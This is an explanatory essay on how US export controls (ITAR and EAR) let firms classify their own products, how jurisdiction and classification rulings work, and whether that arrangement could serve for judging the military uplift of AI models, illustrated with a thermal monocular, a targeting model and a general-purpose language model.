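# Exporter self-classification as a model for judging the military uplift of AI models

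## How US export law divides the judgment between firms and the state

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and know-how may leave the country, for whom and for what purpose. The United States has two main systems. The State Department controls weapons and other defense items, and the Commerce Department controls mostly dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In both systems, the exporting company first decides which rules cover its product, and the government gets involved later, if at all. That arrangement may help with the newer problem of who should judge how much an AI model adds to someone's ability to carry out a military task.

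### The two regimes

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC). The items they cover, from warships to missile parts, are listed on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Items with a specific entry under the EAR are on the Commerce Control List. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) lists the main statutes behind the two systems, including the Arms Export Control Act for defense articles and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now the main basis for the EAR.

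The EAR cover many more items than their list describes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere, except items that another agency exclusively controls and certain published or academic information. Items that are subject to the EAR but not described by any entry on the list, such as an ordinary desk lamp, are classified as EAR99. Most EAR99 exports need no license, though the destination, buyer or intended use can make one necessary.

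Commerce also controls less sensitive military items that were once on the Munitions List, known as the 600 series, so the two lists do not simply separate military goods from civilian ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* counts 181,114 shipments of these items by US companies that year, worth over $8 billion, with military aircraft and related goods as the largest category.

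The regimes differ more in how much the government reviews in advance. Arms generally need a license for most destinations, while many Commerce-controlled items need none, according to *Export Controls* (2007), testimony by GAO, the audit office of Congress. A firm that picks the wrong list may therefore get the wrong degree of scrutiny. GAO raised this risk about items that State and Commerce both claimed, because exporters were in effect deciding which restrictions applied until the departments settled such disputes.

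### What counts as an export

The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses* uses "item" to mean a commodity, software or technology, so information can count as an item even if nothing physical crosses a border.

The ITAR call the information they control "technical data". The current definition, in the eCFR's *Technical data* (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair or modify a defense article, such as blueprints, plans and instructions. It also covers software directly related to defense articles. It excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic marketing descriptions. The EAR's counterpart is "technology", broadly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item; the EAR treat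 software as a separate kind of item. The ITAR also control defense services, which include military training and advice to foreign forces, according to the copy of the definition at CustomsMobile.

An export is usually a shipment or transmission out of the United States. But the EAR also treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Someone can release technology by discussing it with the foreign person or by letting them inspect equipment that reveals it. Sharing object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, is not a deemed export.

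The two regimes assign such a release to different countries. The EAR look only to the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. Suppose an engineer grew up an Indian citizen and later became a Canadian one. If her American employer shows her controlled source code under the EAR, it has exported the code to Canada. If it shows her technical data under the ITAR, it has exported the data to both Canada and India. The employer needs to know how its material is classified before she opens the file, so the question comes up in everyday work, well before any customs paperwork.

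### Who decides, and in what order

The exporter classifies the item first. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes companies as responsible for determining which department to deal with and which requirements apply. The firm starts with the Munitions List. If an entry there describes the item, it is a defense article and the firm does not need to check the Commerce Control List, according to CustomsMobile's *Commerce Control List Order of Review*. Otherwise the firm goes through the Commerce Control List, and if nothing there fits, the item is EAR99. The firm's own staff apply the tests for a fit, which can be intricate.

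A foreign buyer who wants to pass an item on must also know its classification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* advise the buyer to ask the manufacturer and, if no reliable answer exists, to work out the classification on its own.

A firm that cannot tell whether the Munitions List covers its item can ask DDTC for a jurisdiction ruling, a procedure mainly for cases where "doubt exists" (eCFR, *Commodity jurisdiction*). If the item is clearly not on that list but the right Commerce entry is unclear, the firm can ask BIS for a classification ruling. Only State can decide which of the two regimes applies, because the EAR give Commerce no authority to do so, as BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register (2010). These requests are mostly voluntary, though BIS requires a classification request in limited instances because of the nature of the item.

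When an export requires a license, the government reviews it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives the application, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2025). In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications, of which it approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent and denied 2 percent. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports about 30,500 applications for calendar year 2025.

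The government can also investigate exports afterward and penalize a firm that judged wrongly. It can override the published lists for a single firm by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce tells the firm that it needs a license for specified exports. In June 2026 the government used this kind of power on an AI developer, Anthropic.

### How little the government sees beforehand

Most US exports leave the country without review by a licensing officer. In fiscal year 2023, exports under a BIS license came to $8.5 billion, or 0.4 percent of all US exports. Another $18.2 billion, about 0.9 percent, left under license exceptions, which are standing permissions in the regulations. The firm judges whether its shipment meets the conditions for an exception. The remaining 98.7 percent left under neither, though this includes arms licensed by the State Department. The International Trade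 Administration says that about 95 percent of exported items need no license, and that exporters must determine whether their own products need one.

According to GAO, firms obtained licenses in 2005 for only 1.5 percent, by value, of dual-use exports listed on the Commerce Control List, and they exported 99.98 percent of EAR99 items without a license (both figures exclude exports to Canada). These figures depend on how firms classified their own items. If a company wrongly classified a controlled sensor as EAR99 and shipped it without a license, the 99.98 percent includes that export. The figures are therefore good evidence that the system relies heavily on exporters, but they don't measure how often exporters classify items correctly.

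Rulings are also scarce. In fiscal year 2023, BIS closed 3,700 classification requests, of which 1,100 concerned encryption, and gave the State Department its recommendation on 191 jurisdiction requests. These counts are not directly comparable with the volume of trade, because a ruling covers a product and not a shipment. They are still small for a country whose exports that year were roughly $2 trillion, based on the percentages above.

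Exporters put the classification on their shipping documents and, for many exports, in an electronic filing. These records show officials what the firm concluded, but they don't mean the government agreed. Closer examination usually comes later and only in a few cases. When investigators suspect a violation, BIS licensing officers determine the correct classification and whether the export needed a license. They did this 1,476 times for their own enforcement office in fiscal year 2023 and 1,935 times for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Of the 1,840 checks on foreign end users that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 took place after the goods had shipped.

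### Why the firm goes first

Firms classify their own exports partly because the government has a small staff for the work. The arm of BIS that reviews license applications and writes the rules had 218 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, one more than in 2013, according to GAO. A staff of that size could not classify every product that American firms sell abroad, let alone every technical drawing that a foreign colleague might see.

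Firms also classify their own products because they know them better than officials do, and the ruling procedures themselves give the best evidence for this. Under the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, State decides whether an article belongs on the Munitions List by weighing its form and fit, its function and performance, and other information from the applicant, including the history of the product's design, development and use. Much of this evidence exists only in the company's files. An official would have to ask the firm why a part has its shape or which customer first paid for it. Commerce likewise expects a firm that requests a classification to propose one or explain which ambiguity prevented it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's filing instructions. Even an official ruling therefore starts from the firm's account of its own product.

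The firm has a commercial interest in a lenient classification. The law still leaves the judgment to the firm, but makes it liable for getting it wrong.

### Military uplift is a different question

Military uplift means how much an AI model raises an actor's chance of achieving a military task, compared with the best means the actor has without it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best other means)

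The second term is the baseline. In an invented example, a militia wants to build a drone that holds its course under radio jamming. It has a 20 percent chance of success using manuals, search engines and a hired engineer, and a 30 percent chance if it also uses the model, so the uplift is 10 percentage points.

The same model gives no uplift to a state with a mature drone industry, which would succeed 95 times in 100 with or without it. Uplift depends on the actor and the task as well as the model, so it can change while the model stays the same. If another developer publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download, the militia's baseline rises to 30 percent and the first model's uplift falls to zero. Subtracting the baseline can also mislead when the chances of success are small. A rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent is less than one percentage point, but it makes success ten times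 as likely. For a weapon that could kill thousands, that may matter more than the militia's 10-point gain. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline.

To classify an item for export, a firm checks whether it fits a description on a list. The classification doesn't depend on who the customer is. The firm considers the destination, end user and end use in the next step, when it works out whether a particular sale needs a license. Neither step requires anyone to estimate how much the item would improve the buyer's chance of success at anything.

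Export law comes close to the idea of uplift in two places. First, it excludes published information, which serves as a crude baseline because material that everyone can already read adds little to what an adversary could do. Second, Category XXI of the Munitions List covers articles that warrant control because they confer "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The State Department weighs the article's function and performance, as well as the controls that other nations place on such items, which has some bearing on whether a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. But officials still treat this "advantage" as a property of the article and do not compare how likely a named actor is to succeed with and without it.

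Even the one entry written for AI models identifies what it covers by description. A Commerce rule created the entry in January 2025 to cover the weights, or learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, of certain advanced models. BIS announced that year that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but the rule remains codified, and the law firm Pillsbury advises exporters to keep assessing their transactions against it.

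The harder difficulty is that the knowledge needed to judge uplift is split between developers and governments. A manufacturer of missile parts knows the part and has a fair idea of what missile parts are for. An AI developer knows how it trained its model, what the model can do in tests and how well the safeguards hold. It usually does not know which step is holding up a foreign weapons program, or what that program can already manage without help. Governments have weapons laboratories and intelligence services that study these questions, and much of what they learn is secret, but they know far less than the developer about the model. The split isn't absolute, since developers hire specialists and government institutes test models. But it still complicates the calculation of uplift, which is the chance of success with the model minus the baseline chance without it. Estimating the baseline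 falls largely to the state, and estimating the chance with the model requires both parties.

Self-classification makes sense when the firm has most of the knowledge needed to judge its product. For military uplift, an AI developer may have about half. It is unclear whether the same division of labour could still work, with the developer judging first, asking the state when in doubt and answering for its mistakes, and the state able to overrule it. There appears to be no published proposal to apply this exact arrangement to the military uplift of AI models, so the case for or against it has to rest on how well each part of the export system has worked and how judging a model differs from judging other exports.

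## The tests a firm applies to its own product

To classify a product, a firm compares it with written descriptions in the order the regulations set. Some descriptions set numerical limits that an engineer can check by measurement. Others depend on what the developer intended years earlier, which the firm has to establish from its own files. For AI models, these tests of purpose cover a model trained for a weapon but mostly miss a general-purpose one, whatever it can do.

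### The order of review

The firm starts with the Munitions List. Under the Department of State's *Purpose and Definitions*, the opening part of the ITAR, the firm uses the product's general characteristics to find the right category among the list's 21, then tries to match specific features to an entry. An article can be on the list because an entry names it or because it falls into a catch-all for things "specially designed" for another listed article. If both apply, the entry that names the article prevails. A defense article normally stays under the ITAR even after someone builds it into a civilian product.

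If nothing on the Munitions List fits, the firm turns to the Commerce Control List and works through six steps, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the regulations:

1. Find the category, numbered 0 to 9, that suits the item's general characteristics.
2. Find the product group within it, lettered A to E. Software and technology have groups of their own.
3. Look for a military entry that names the item. These are the 600 series and the similar "9x515" entries for spacecraft.
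4. Check the catch-all paragraphs of those military entries, which cover unnamed parts specially designed for military items.
5. Go through the remaining entries in the product group, which are mostly dual-use.
6. If no entry describes the item, it is EAR99.

The military entries take precedence, so an item that fits both a 600-series entry and an ordinary dual-use entry goes into the 600 series. Controls generally get lighter further down the sequence, so a firm gains some freedom to export each time it concludes that an entry doesn't fit.

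### Numbers, functions and purposes

Many entries set a measurable limit. The eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* covers flamethrowers with an effective range of at least 20 meters. The entries often fix the conditions of measurement too, so two firms with the same equipment should get roughly the same answer. A rocket's range is the greatest distance it can travel with a full load of fuel, in a standard atmosphere with no wind, ignoring any operational restrictions. Infrared scouting systems are covered if they can recognize a target in real time from more than 3 kilometers away, and the target is a NATO standard tank target that measures 2.3 by 2.3 meters from the front.

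Some entries describe a function without giving a number. One covers flight control systems that change an aircraft's path, without input from the pilot or operator, to reduce danger from hostile threats. Another covers control systems for drones that can swarm, which includes flying in formation and adapting to a changing threat without human input. A maker of drone autopilots can check its product for either behavior, whatever its reasons for building it.

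Those reasons do matter where an entry uses the phrase "specially designed". According to the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the draft definition of December 2010 came with a promise to keep the phrase only where international commitments required it or no other reasonable option existed. In a 2013 rule the department again described its aim as a "more positive control list", with fewer catch-alls. The phrase still appears in most categories of the Munitions List, presumably because the drafters could not name every small part of every weapon.

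### What "specially designed" catches and releases

The definition of "specially designed" has two stages, which exporters informally call the "catch" and the "release". The eCFR's *Specially designed* gives two ways an item can be caught. The first is that its development gave it "properties peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels", characteristics or functions in the relevant entry. The regulation's example is a vehicle for combat swimmers that docks with a submarine. The second is that the item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a defense article, which includes even an ordinary screw in a missile.

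The release then lets many of these items go. It applies to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, but not to complete end-items, and any one of five grounds is enough:

- State has already ruled that the item falls under the EAR.
- The item is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or something similarly basic.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as an item in a product that is or was in production and that the Munitions List does not name.
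- Its developer knew that it would serve both listed defense articles and unlisted products.
- Its developer made it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

The last two grounds depend on what the developer knew during development. A developer counts as having known a fact if it was aware that the fact was highly probable or deliberately avoided learning it. The firm also needs documents from that period, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Without them it cannot use either ground, even if its account is true.

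Category XII, which covers night vision and other imaging equipment, has a similar rule for systems "specially designed for a military end user". A firm that classifies its own system must rely on documents from the time of development, so it can't use records written later to show a civilian purpose. According to the eCFR text, the State Department may also consider later information when it makes a jurisdiction ruling. This gives a firm that developed its system for civilian use but kept poor records a reason to request a ruling.

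Commerce's definition of "specially designed" has the same two stages, although its releases differ in detail. The firm may have to apply the test again at steps 4 and 5.

### Equivalent performance and critical advantage

State can also control an article that no entry describes yet. Under the ITAR, it may designate an article whose performance is equivalent to that of a listed defense article, and it must designate one that provides a "critical military or intelligence advantage" great enough to warrant control. Such an article goes into Category XXI until State amends the category where it belongs. The buyer's intended use is not, by itself, a factor.

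Neither criterion is part of the firm's order of review. The director of DDTC's policy office decides what goes in Category XXI, so a firm can hardly misclassify a product under it before the director has decided.

For equivalent performance, under section 120.12(b) in the eCFR, officials weigh the same evidence as they do for an article that may fit an existing entry, from its form and fit to its design history. The ITAR define the main terms for software as well as hardware:

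| Term | Meaning for software |
|---|---|
| Form | Its design, logic flow and algorithms |
| Fit | Its ability to connect with a defense article |
| Function | What it does, either on its own or in direct relation to a defense article |
| Performance capability | How effectively it performs its designated function |

For critical advantage, section 120.12(c) drops form, fit and design history, which leaves function, performance capability and foreign controls.

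This is fairly close to a test of uplift, but none of these factors identifies an actor or a task, and foreign controls are only a rough guide to the baseline. Another country may control an item and still sell it to the buyer, or may not control an item that nobody there can make. A new night-vision device might give a critical advantage to an insurgent group and none to an army that already has better equipment, but the criterion does not distinguish between the two cases.

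Critical advantage depends on what an article can do, regardless of who made it or why, and the word "advantage" implies a comparison. The older law put more weight on origin. In the ITAR edition published by the Department of State (1999), the policy for designating articles began with whether they had been specifically designed, adapted or modified for a military application.

### A thermal monocular at each step

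Thermal imaging is a useful example because it is on both lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *2012 Night Vision Assessment* studied equipment divided between Category XII and two Commerce entries, 6A002 and 6A003.

Suppose a firm makes a hand-held thermal monocular for mountain rescue teams and wildlife wardens. Its sensor is an uncooled microbolometer, a grid of elements that respond to heat at wavelengths of 8,000 to 14,000 nanometers. The monocular produces 30 frames a second, and a user can recognize a tank-sized object through it at about 800 meters.

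The firm finds an entry in Category XII of the Munitions List for monoculars with infrared arrays, but it covers only those specially designed for a military end user. The firm's marketing plan from the time lists rescue teams and wardens, so the entry does not apply, though the firm should check who the wardens are because national police count as military end users. The monocular is also not a weapon sight, and its recognition range is well short of 3 kilometers, so the Munitions List doesn't cover it. State could in theory designate it for equivalent performance or critical advantage, but is unlikely to do so for ordinary rescue equipment.

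The firm next checks the military entries on the Commerce list. The relevant one is 7A611, where Commerce placed items that the government removed from Category XII, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. Neither the entry's named items nor its catch-all covers the monocular, which the firm did not develop for military use or as part of a military item.

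The firm finds a match among the dual-use entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) described the controlled cameras by array type and the same wavelength range, without reference to purpose. The Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid* places imaging cameras with such arrays in entry 6A003.b.4. A 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to cameras of 9 frames a second or fewer under a separate, less restrictive entry, 6A993.a. The monocular runs at 30 frames a second, so it stays in 6A003.b.4, but it would move to 6A993.a if the firm slowed it to 9. Neither version would fall under EAR99, although a carrying pouch sold on its own probably would.

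Suppose a manufacturer of rifle sights wants to buy the camera's core, meaning the sensor with its electronics. The catch covers the core because it is a component for use in a thermal rifle sight, which is a defense article. But the release applies, because the same core is already in production in an unlisted product, the monocular. The Munitions List therefore doesn't cover the core, and the firm checks the Commerce list the same way. If the manufacturer instead pays for a new version that survives recoil, with no civilian product in mind, the release fails and the new core belongs in Category XII, even if it produces the same pictures as the old one.

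### "Required" and a model built for targeting

In a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann examined how these tests apply to algorithms, training data and AI models. Brockmann starts from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its lists cover software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They cover technology, which might include a trained model, only if it is "required" to achieve the controlled performance, characteristics or functions of an item.

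Both tests depend on a close tie between the model and a particular controlled item. Brockmann suggests looking for that tie at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they will rarely count as required, even for a controlled model. But people choose and label training data with a goal in mind, so the data set increasingly reflects the abilities they want. Arms manufacturers often build or commission their own data sets, which makes the purpose easier to establish. Brockmann is interpreting the rules, not studying official rulings, and notes that states interpret the rules differently. But the text of the US rules leads to similar results.

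A contractor might fine-tune (further train) a general image-and-text model on labeled infrared pictures of armored vehicles. The model would then propose targets inside a tank's fire control system.

Category XII of the Munitions List covers fire control systems. The model isn't a complete system, but the category also covers directly related technical data, including software. If model weights count as information rather than software, they must be "required" for the design, operation or another listed activity involving the fire control system, and weights trained to find the system's targets very likely are. The Munitions List therefore covers the model, and the review stops there.

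The contractor would do no better under the "specially designed" test. The model is software for use with a defense article, and the contract and labels both show a single military purpose. The contractor could argue that the model has the same form as the civilian original because fine-tuning left its architecture alone. But to be released from the definition on that ground, the model would also need the same function and performance as the original, and the contractor paid to change both. If the contractor later put the model into a civilian security camera, the model would normally remain under the ITAR.

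In *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026), Friling Law similarly considers AI that identifies targets or guides weapons unlikely to count as commercially separable from the weapon. The firm cites no rulings, so this is only a practitioner's opinion, but the regulation is hard to read any other way in this case.

### A general-purpose language model

Suppose a model that millions of people use to write code and summarize documents can also help a competent engineer design a drone that resists jamming.

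The firm finds no category of the Munitions List that matches its product's general characteristics, with one possible exception. Category IX covers otherwise unlisted software that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management or the effects of listed weapons. Read literally, that might include a language model that can run a plausible war game. The entry appears among military trainers and simulators, so the drafters probably had something narrower in mind. Still, it shows how broadly an entry can be read when it depends on what software can do and sets no level of performance.

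The "specially designed" test gives a clearer answer. Broad competence in engineering is hardly "peculiarly responsible" for the performance of a listed weapon. If an army connects the model to a command system, the model may fall into the catch as software for use with a defense article. But the developer can use the general-purpose release if it had no particular product in mind, or the mixed-use release if it planned from the start to supply both military systems and hospitals. Knowing about the military customers doesn't rule out the mixed-use release, so long as the developer can prove it also planned for civilian products. AI companies usually have plenty of marketing plans they could use as evidence.

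"Required" mostly misses the model too. Brockmann acknowledges that off-the-shelf models for many purposes may end up in sensitive military systems, but argues that controls could not cover all transfers of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The exemptions for published information and general engineering principles narrow the test further. (Whether a model's answers can contain controlled information is a separate problem.)

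The military entries on the Commerce list do not cover the model, for the same reasons. Among the other entries, the firm has to consider the unenforced one for model weights, which sets a limit based on the computation used in training. A model below that limit is probably EAR99. If the developer publishes the weights, the model may fall outside the EAR.

Controls on end use fill part of the gap. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, drew attention to them when GPT-4 was new. Exporters need a license for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if they know it will help someone develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles. BIS can also warn an exporter about a particular transaction. But these controls don't apply to a developer that has neither this knowledge nor a warning. For conventional weapons, Brockmann describes a narrower international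 catch-all control that covers military use in destinations under a UN arms embargo. An unidentified customer with a drone workshop may fall outside both types of control.

Export classification can therefore be stricter for the product that gives less uplift. The Munitions List covers the targeting model even if it adds almost nothing for an army that already has an equally good system. The language model can remain EAR99 even if it raises a militia's chance of building its drone from 20 to 30 percent. The tests are working as designed in both cases, because they depend on a product's link to a military purpose or to particular controlled items, and the language model's military usefulness is a by-product of its general ability.

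### What a list entry for uplift would have to specify

Brockmann proposes new list entries for sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make data and models easier to classify. An entry for military uplift could borrow the drafting method and use a test result as its parameter. It would have to settle at least these points:

- The task and what counts as success. "Helps with drones" is too vague, while holding a course for ten minutes under a stated level of jamming is something people can test.
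- The actor, including its skills, money, equipment and time.
- The baseline on a stated date, including any rival models.
- The size of the increase that triggers control, in percentage points, as a ratio or both.
- The condition of the model during the test, including its tools, any further training and whether its safeguards are active.
- The events that oblige the firm to test again, such as a new version or a change in the baseline.

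Existing entries offer precedents for some of this. The list uses a standard tank target because real targets vary, and an uplift entry could use a standard actor for the same reason, perhaps three engineers with no weapons experience and a fixed budget. The rule on rocket range ignores operational restrictions, so a firm would likewise test its model without safeguards, at least if customers can download the weights and remove the safeguards themselves. The case for counting safeguards is stronger when customers can reach the model only through the firm's servers, because the firm keeps control of the safeguards.

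Measurement would be much harder than for a camera. Suppose the limit is a rise in success rate from 20 to 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, a firm would need about 290 teams with the model and 290 without it. No firm will run a trial like that for every release, and nobody should run the full task for a biological weapon. The entry would need substitutes, such as scores on separate steps of the task, and some evidence that those scores predict success at the whole task.

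The firm would need the baseline to classify its own model, but publishing it would also raise a problem of secrecy. If the government published an accurate account of what a foreign weapons program cannot yet do, it would expose its intelligence and show other weapons developers which step to work on. A public entry would probably have to assume a standard actor with publicly available means, so it could be badly wrong about the programs that worry the government most.

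## How a firm asks the government for a ruling

If the maker of the thermal monocular has lost its marketing plan and other design records, it can't rule out the Munitions List on its own, so it has a reason to ask the State Department for a jurisdiction ruling. The Commerce Department offers classification rulings and advisory opinions, the latter of which can tell a firm whether a particular sale needs a license.

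### What goes into a jurisdiction request

The firm files form DS-4076 through DDTC's website. Manufacturers of defense articles must register with DDTC, but a firm can file the form without registering first. The State Department's *Instructions for Preparing and Submitting Form DS-4076* divide the form into 16 blocks. One block turns much of the "specially designed" test into questions, such as whether the firm developed the item knowing that it would go into a particular product like the F/A-18 fighter.

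In other blocks, the firm gives facts that officials can compare with those answers. It reports who paid for development. If a US agency did, the firm gives the agency's share of the funding and attaches the contract or statement of work. It lists military and civilian sales over the past five years, with the buyer, country, end use and number of units. If the monocular's maker sold 4,000 units to rescue services and 30 to an army, it has to report both. The firm also describes any military or intelligence applications and gives the product's export history.

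Makers of software answer extra questions, some of which would suit an AI model. They describe the software's intended purpose and likely uses, say whether it contains open-source code, and explain whether someone could separate the algorithms from the data. They also say whether comparable software is available from commercial or government sources, at home or abroad, which gives a rough idea of the baseline for judging uplift.

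The firm can propose the Munitions List category or Commerce entry it thinks fits best and explain why. If it holds relevant classified information, it notes this on the form and arranges a secure handover with the State Department analyst. Someone at the firm then certifies that the answers are accurate and complete, and that the firm has not knowingly left out anything that could affect the result.

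The State Department's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* estimates that all this takes four hours on average. The department bases the estimate on its belief that firms already have the information in some form, such as in their business and tax records. A firm that has lost its design files would probably need longer.

### From filing to decision

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) consults the Defense and Commerce departments on the request, and other agencies and industry where appropriate. Under DDTC's older guidelines, the agencies make recommendations, which DDTC considers before it decides. The current regulation, in the eCFR, adds that the State, Defense and Commerce departments resolve disputes "in accordance with established procedures", but doesn't explain those procedures.

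DDTC must give a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request. If it has not made a final ruling after 45 days, the firm may write to the director of DDTC's policy office to ask for expedited handling. The regulation sets no deadline for the final ruling, and nothing in it lets a firm treat silence as a favorable answer.

The State Department sends its ruling by letter to the person who signed the form. A firm that disagrees can appeal within the department, first to the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls, who must answer in writing within 30 days, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs, for whom the regulation sets no time limit. The firm can also submit the form again with new information, or ask the department to remove an item from the Munitions List if an earlier ruling placed it there.

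For each ruling, State generally publishes the manufacturer, the product's name and description, the decision and the date. The firm can ask State to withhold some of these facts, and State generally protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information in the request. The published facts do not include the reasons for the decision, so another camera maker could learn that a similar monocular fell outside the Munitions List without learning which feature or document determined the outcome.

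### Exporting during the wait

The form's instructions allow a firm to keep exporting the item while State considers the request, but they "strongly" encourage the firm to treat the item as subject to the ITAR in the meantime and to get any license the ITAR would then require.

The reason for the advice is that the law fixes an item's status when the firm manufactures it, and a firm's wrong conclusion doesn't change that status, according to the department's policy guidance *Items Subject to the Jurisdiction of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. The guidance warns that anyone who exports without being certain of an item's status does so "at his or her own peril". If State rules in June that the monocular is a defense article, it was already one in April, when the firm shipped 200 of them without a license.

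Filing a request gives the firm no protection for what it ships before the answer arrives. Waiting can be expensive, because the firm may have to hold back orders or restrict what foreign employees see for a product that turns out to need neither precaution. A competitor that has the same doubts but never files runs the same legal risk, without anyone urging it to wait.

### Who may file

DDTC generally accepts requests only from the original manufacturer or its authorized representative. An exporter that didn't make the item needs a letter from the company that did, and DDTC may return the request without action if the letter is missing. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises a foreign company that holds a US product to ask DDTC for a ruling if it still has doubts after checking the Munitions List, but the company would normally need the manufacturer's cooperation to do so.

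In early 2026, several members of the public responded to State's request for comments on renewing the form with substantially the same objection, that an outsider can't file without the manufacturer's permission. Concerned citizens therefore can't use the form to tell DDTC that a company may be exporting defense articles without authorization. The commenters wanted State to accept such filings even if it returned them without a ruling, since the government would at least have received the information.

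In its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026), the State Department replied that the ruling procedure is the wrong way to report suspected violations. It directed people to its tip line, which takes reports by email and telephone and keeps them confidential. It defended the limit on who may file, saying the manufacturer is normally in the best position to supply the development history and past sales. If the manufacturer is unresponsive or unavailable, anyone may still file with a letter explaining why they have no authorization. DDTC then decides case by case whether it can process the request.

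The tip line gives the commenters most of what they asked for, because they wanted to notify the government. But it doesn't get them a ruling, and State will not tell tipsters what it did in response. An outsider who thinks a company has misread the Munitions List can therefore report the company but will probably never find out whether the reading was wrong.

The State Department's point about evidence is persuasive for hardware. Only the monocular's maker could say what its designers intended, and a rival could file unfounded requests to make trouble for the company.

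### Classification rulings and advisory opinions

A classification request to Commerce is narrower, and the answer is either the exact paragraph of the Commerce Control List that describes the item or EAR99. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the firm files electronically, for up to six items at a time, and attaches specifications detailed enough for officials to compare with the list. The bureau's guidance states that sales brochures don't replace this information and that officials cannot give a definitive classification over the phone. For the monocular, the firm would give the type of sensor, the wavelengths it detects and the frame rate.

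The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* gives the bureau 14 calendar days to answer a classification request and 30 to answer a request for an advisory opinion.

Commerce must refer one kind of classification request to State and Defense. Suppose a firm makes a cooling pump for a military truck, and the pump matches a civilian one except for a repositioned mounting hole. Because of that change, the pump may not qualify for release from the "specially designed" definition. The firm can ask the government to confirm that the change is insignificant, but all three departments must agree. They consider the part's role in the listed item's performance and how the confirmation might affect national security and foreign policy. The firm doesn't have to consider those policy effects when it classifies the pump itself.

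An advisory opinion is Commerce's written guidance on how it interprets the EAR. A firm can ask a general question, or ask whether it needs a license for a specific buyer, use or destination and whether Commerce is likely to grant one. If it asks about a license, the firm must provide all the information it has on the parties and the intended use. A favorable opinion doesn't oblige Commerce to grant the license later.

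A request for an advisory opinion is the only one of the three requests in which the buyer's identity is central. A question about military uplift, such as how much a model would help a particular militia build a drone, resembles this request more than it resembles a request for either kind of product ruling.

A firm that objects to a decision by Commerce can generally appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* explains. Classification rulings are not among the exceptions the rule lists. The firm may ask for an informal hearing, and the Under Secretary must give written reasons for the decision, which is final within the department. The original decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

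### What a classification ruling leaves open

A classification ruling identifies the right entry for an item on the Commerce list. It doesn't establish that Commerce has jurisdiction over the item, because officials assume the firm has already settled that, either on its own or with a ruling from State.

*The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that a classification applies only if the item is subject to the EAR, and that a firm can't rely on it as evidence that the item falls outside the ITAR. The rule describes this limit as a longstanding principle, but the bureau still thought it necessary to start printing a warning about it on every classification it issued. Advisory opinions have the same limit. So do the rulings on "specially designed" parts that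 State and Defense have reviewed, even though State could have decided whether the ITAR covered those parts.

The sections on the effect of a ruling explicitly contradict the section that sets the 14-day limit, which gives "whether or not the item is subject to" the EAR as an example of what the answer will contain. A firm would be unwise to rely on that example.

Suppose the monocular's maker doesn't consult the State Department and gets a classification ruling from the Commerce Department that places its camera in 6A003.b.4. A year later, State examines the development contract, finds that an army paid for the design and rules that the camera belongs in Category XII. Commerce had correctly identified which of its entries described the camera, but its ruling never applied because the camera was a defense article from the day the firm built it.

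### Reasons to ask and reasons not to

The two rulings differ as follows:

| | Jurisdiction ruling | Classification ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the Munitions List cover the item? | Which Commerce entry, if any, describes it? |
| Who decides | State, after consulting Defense and Commerce | Commerce, with the agreement of State and Defense for some requests |
| Time limit | None for the final ruling | 14 calendar days |
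| Appeals | Two levels, both within State | One level, within Commerce |
| Effect | Settles whether the ITAR apply | Settles the entry if the item is subject to the EAR |

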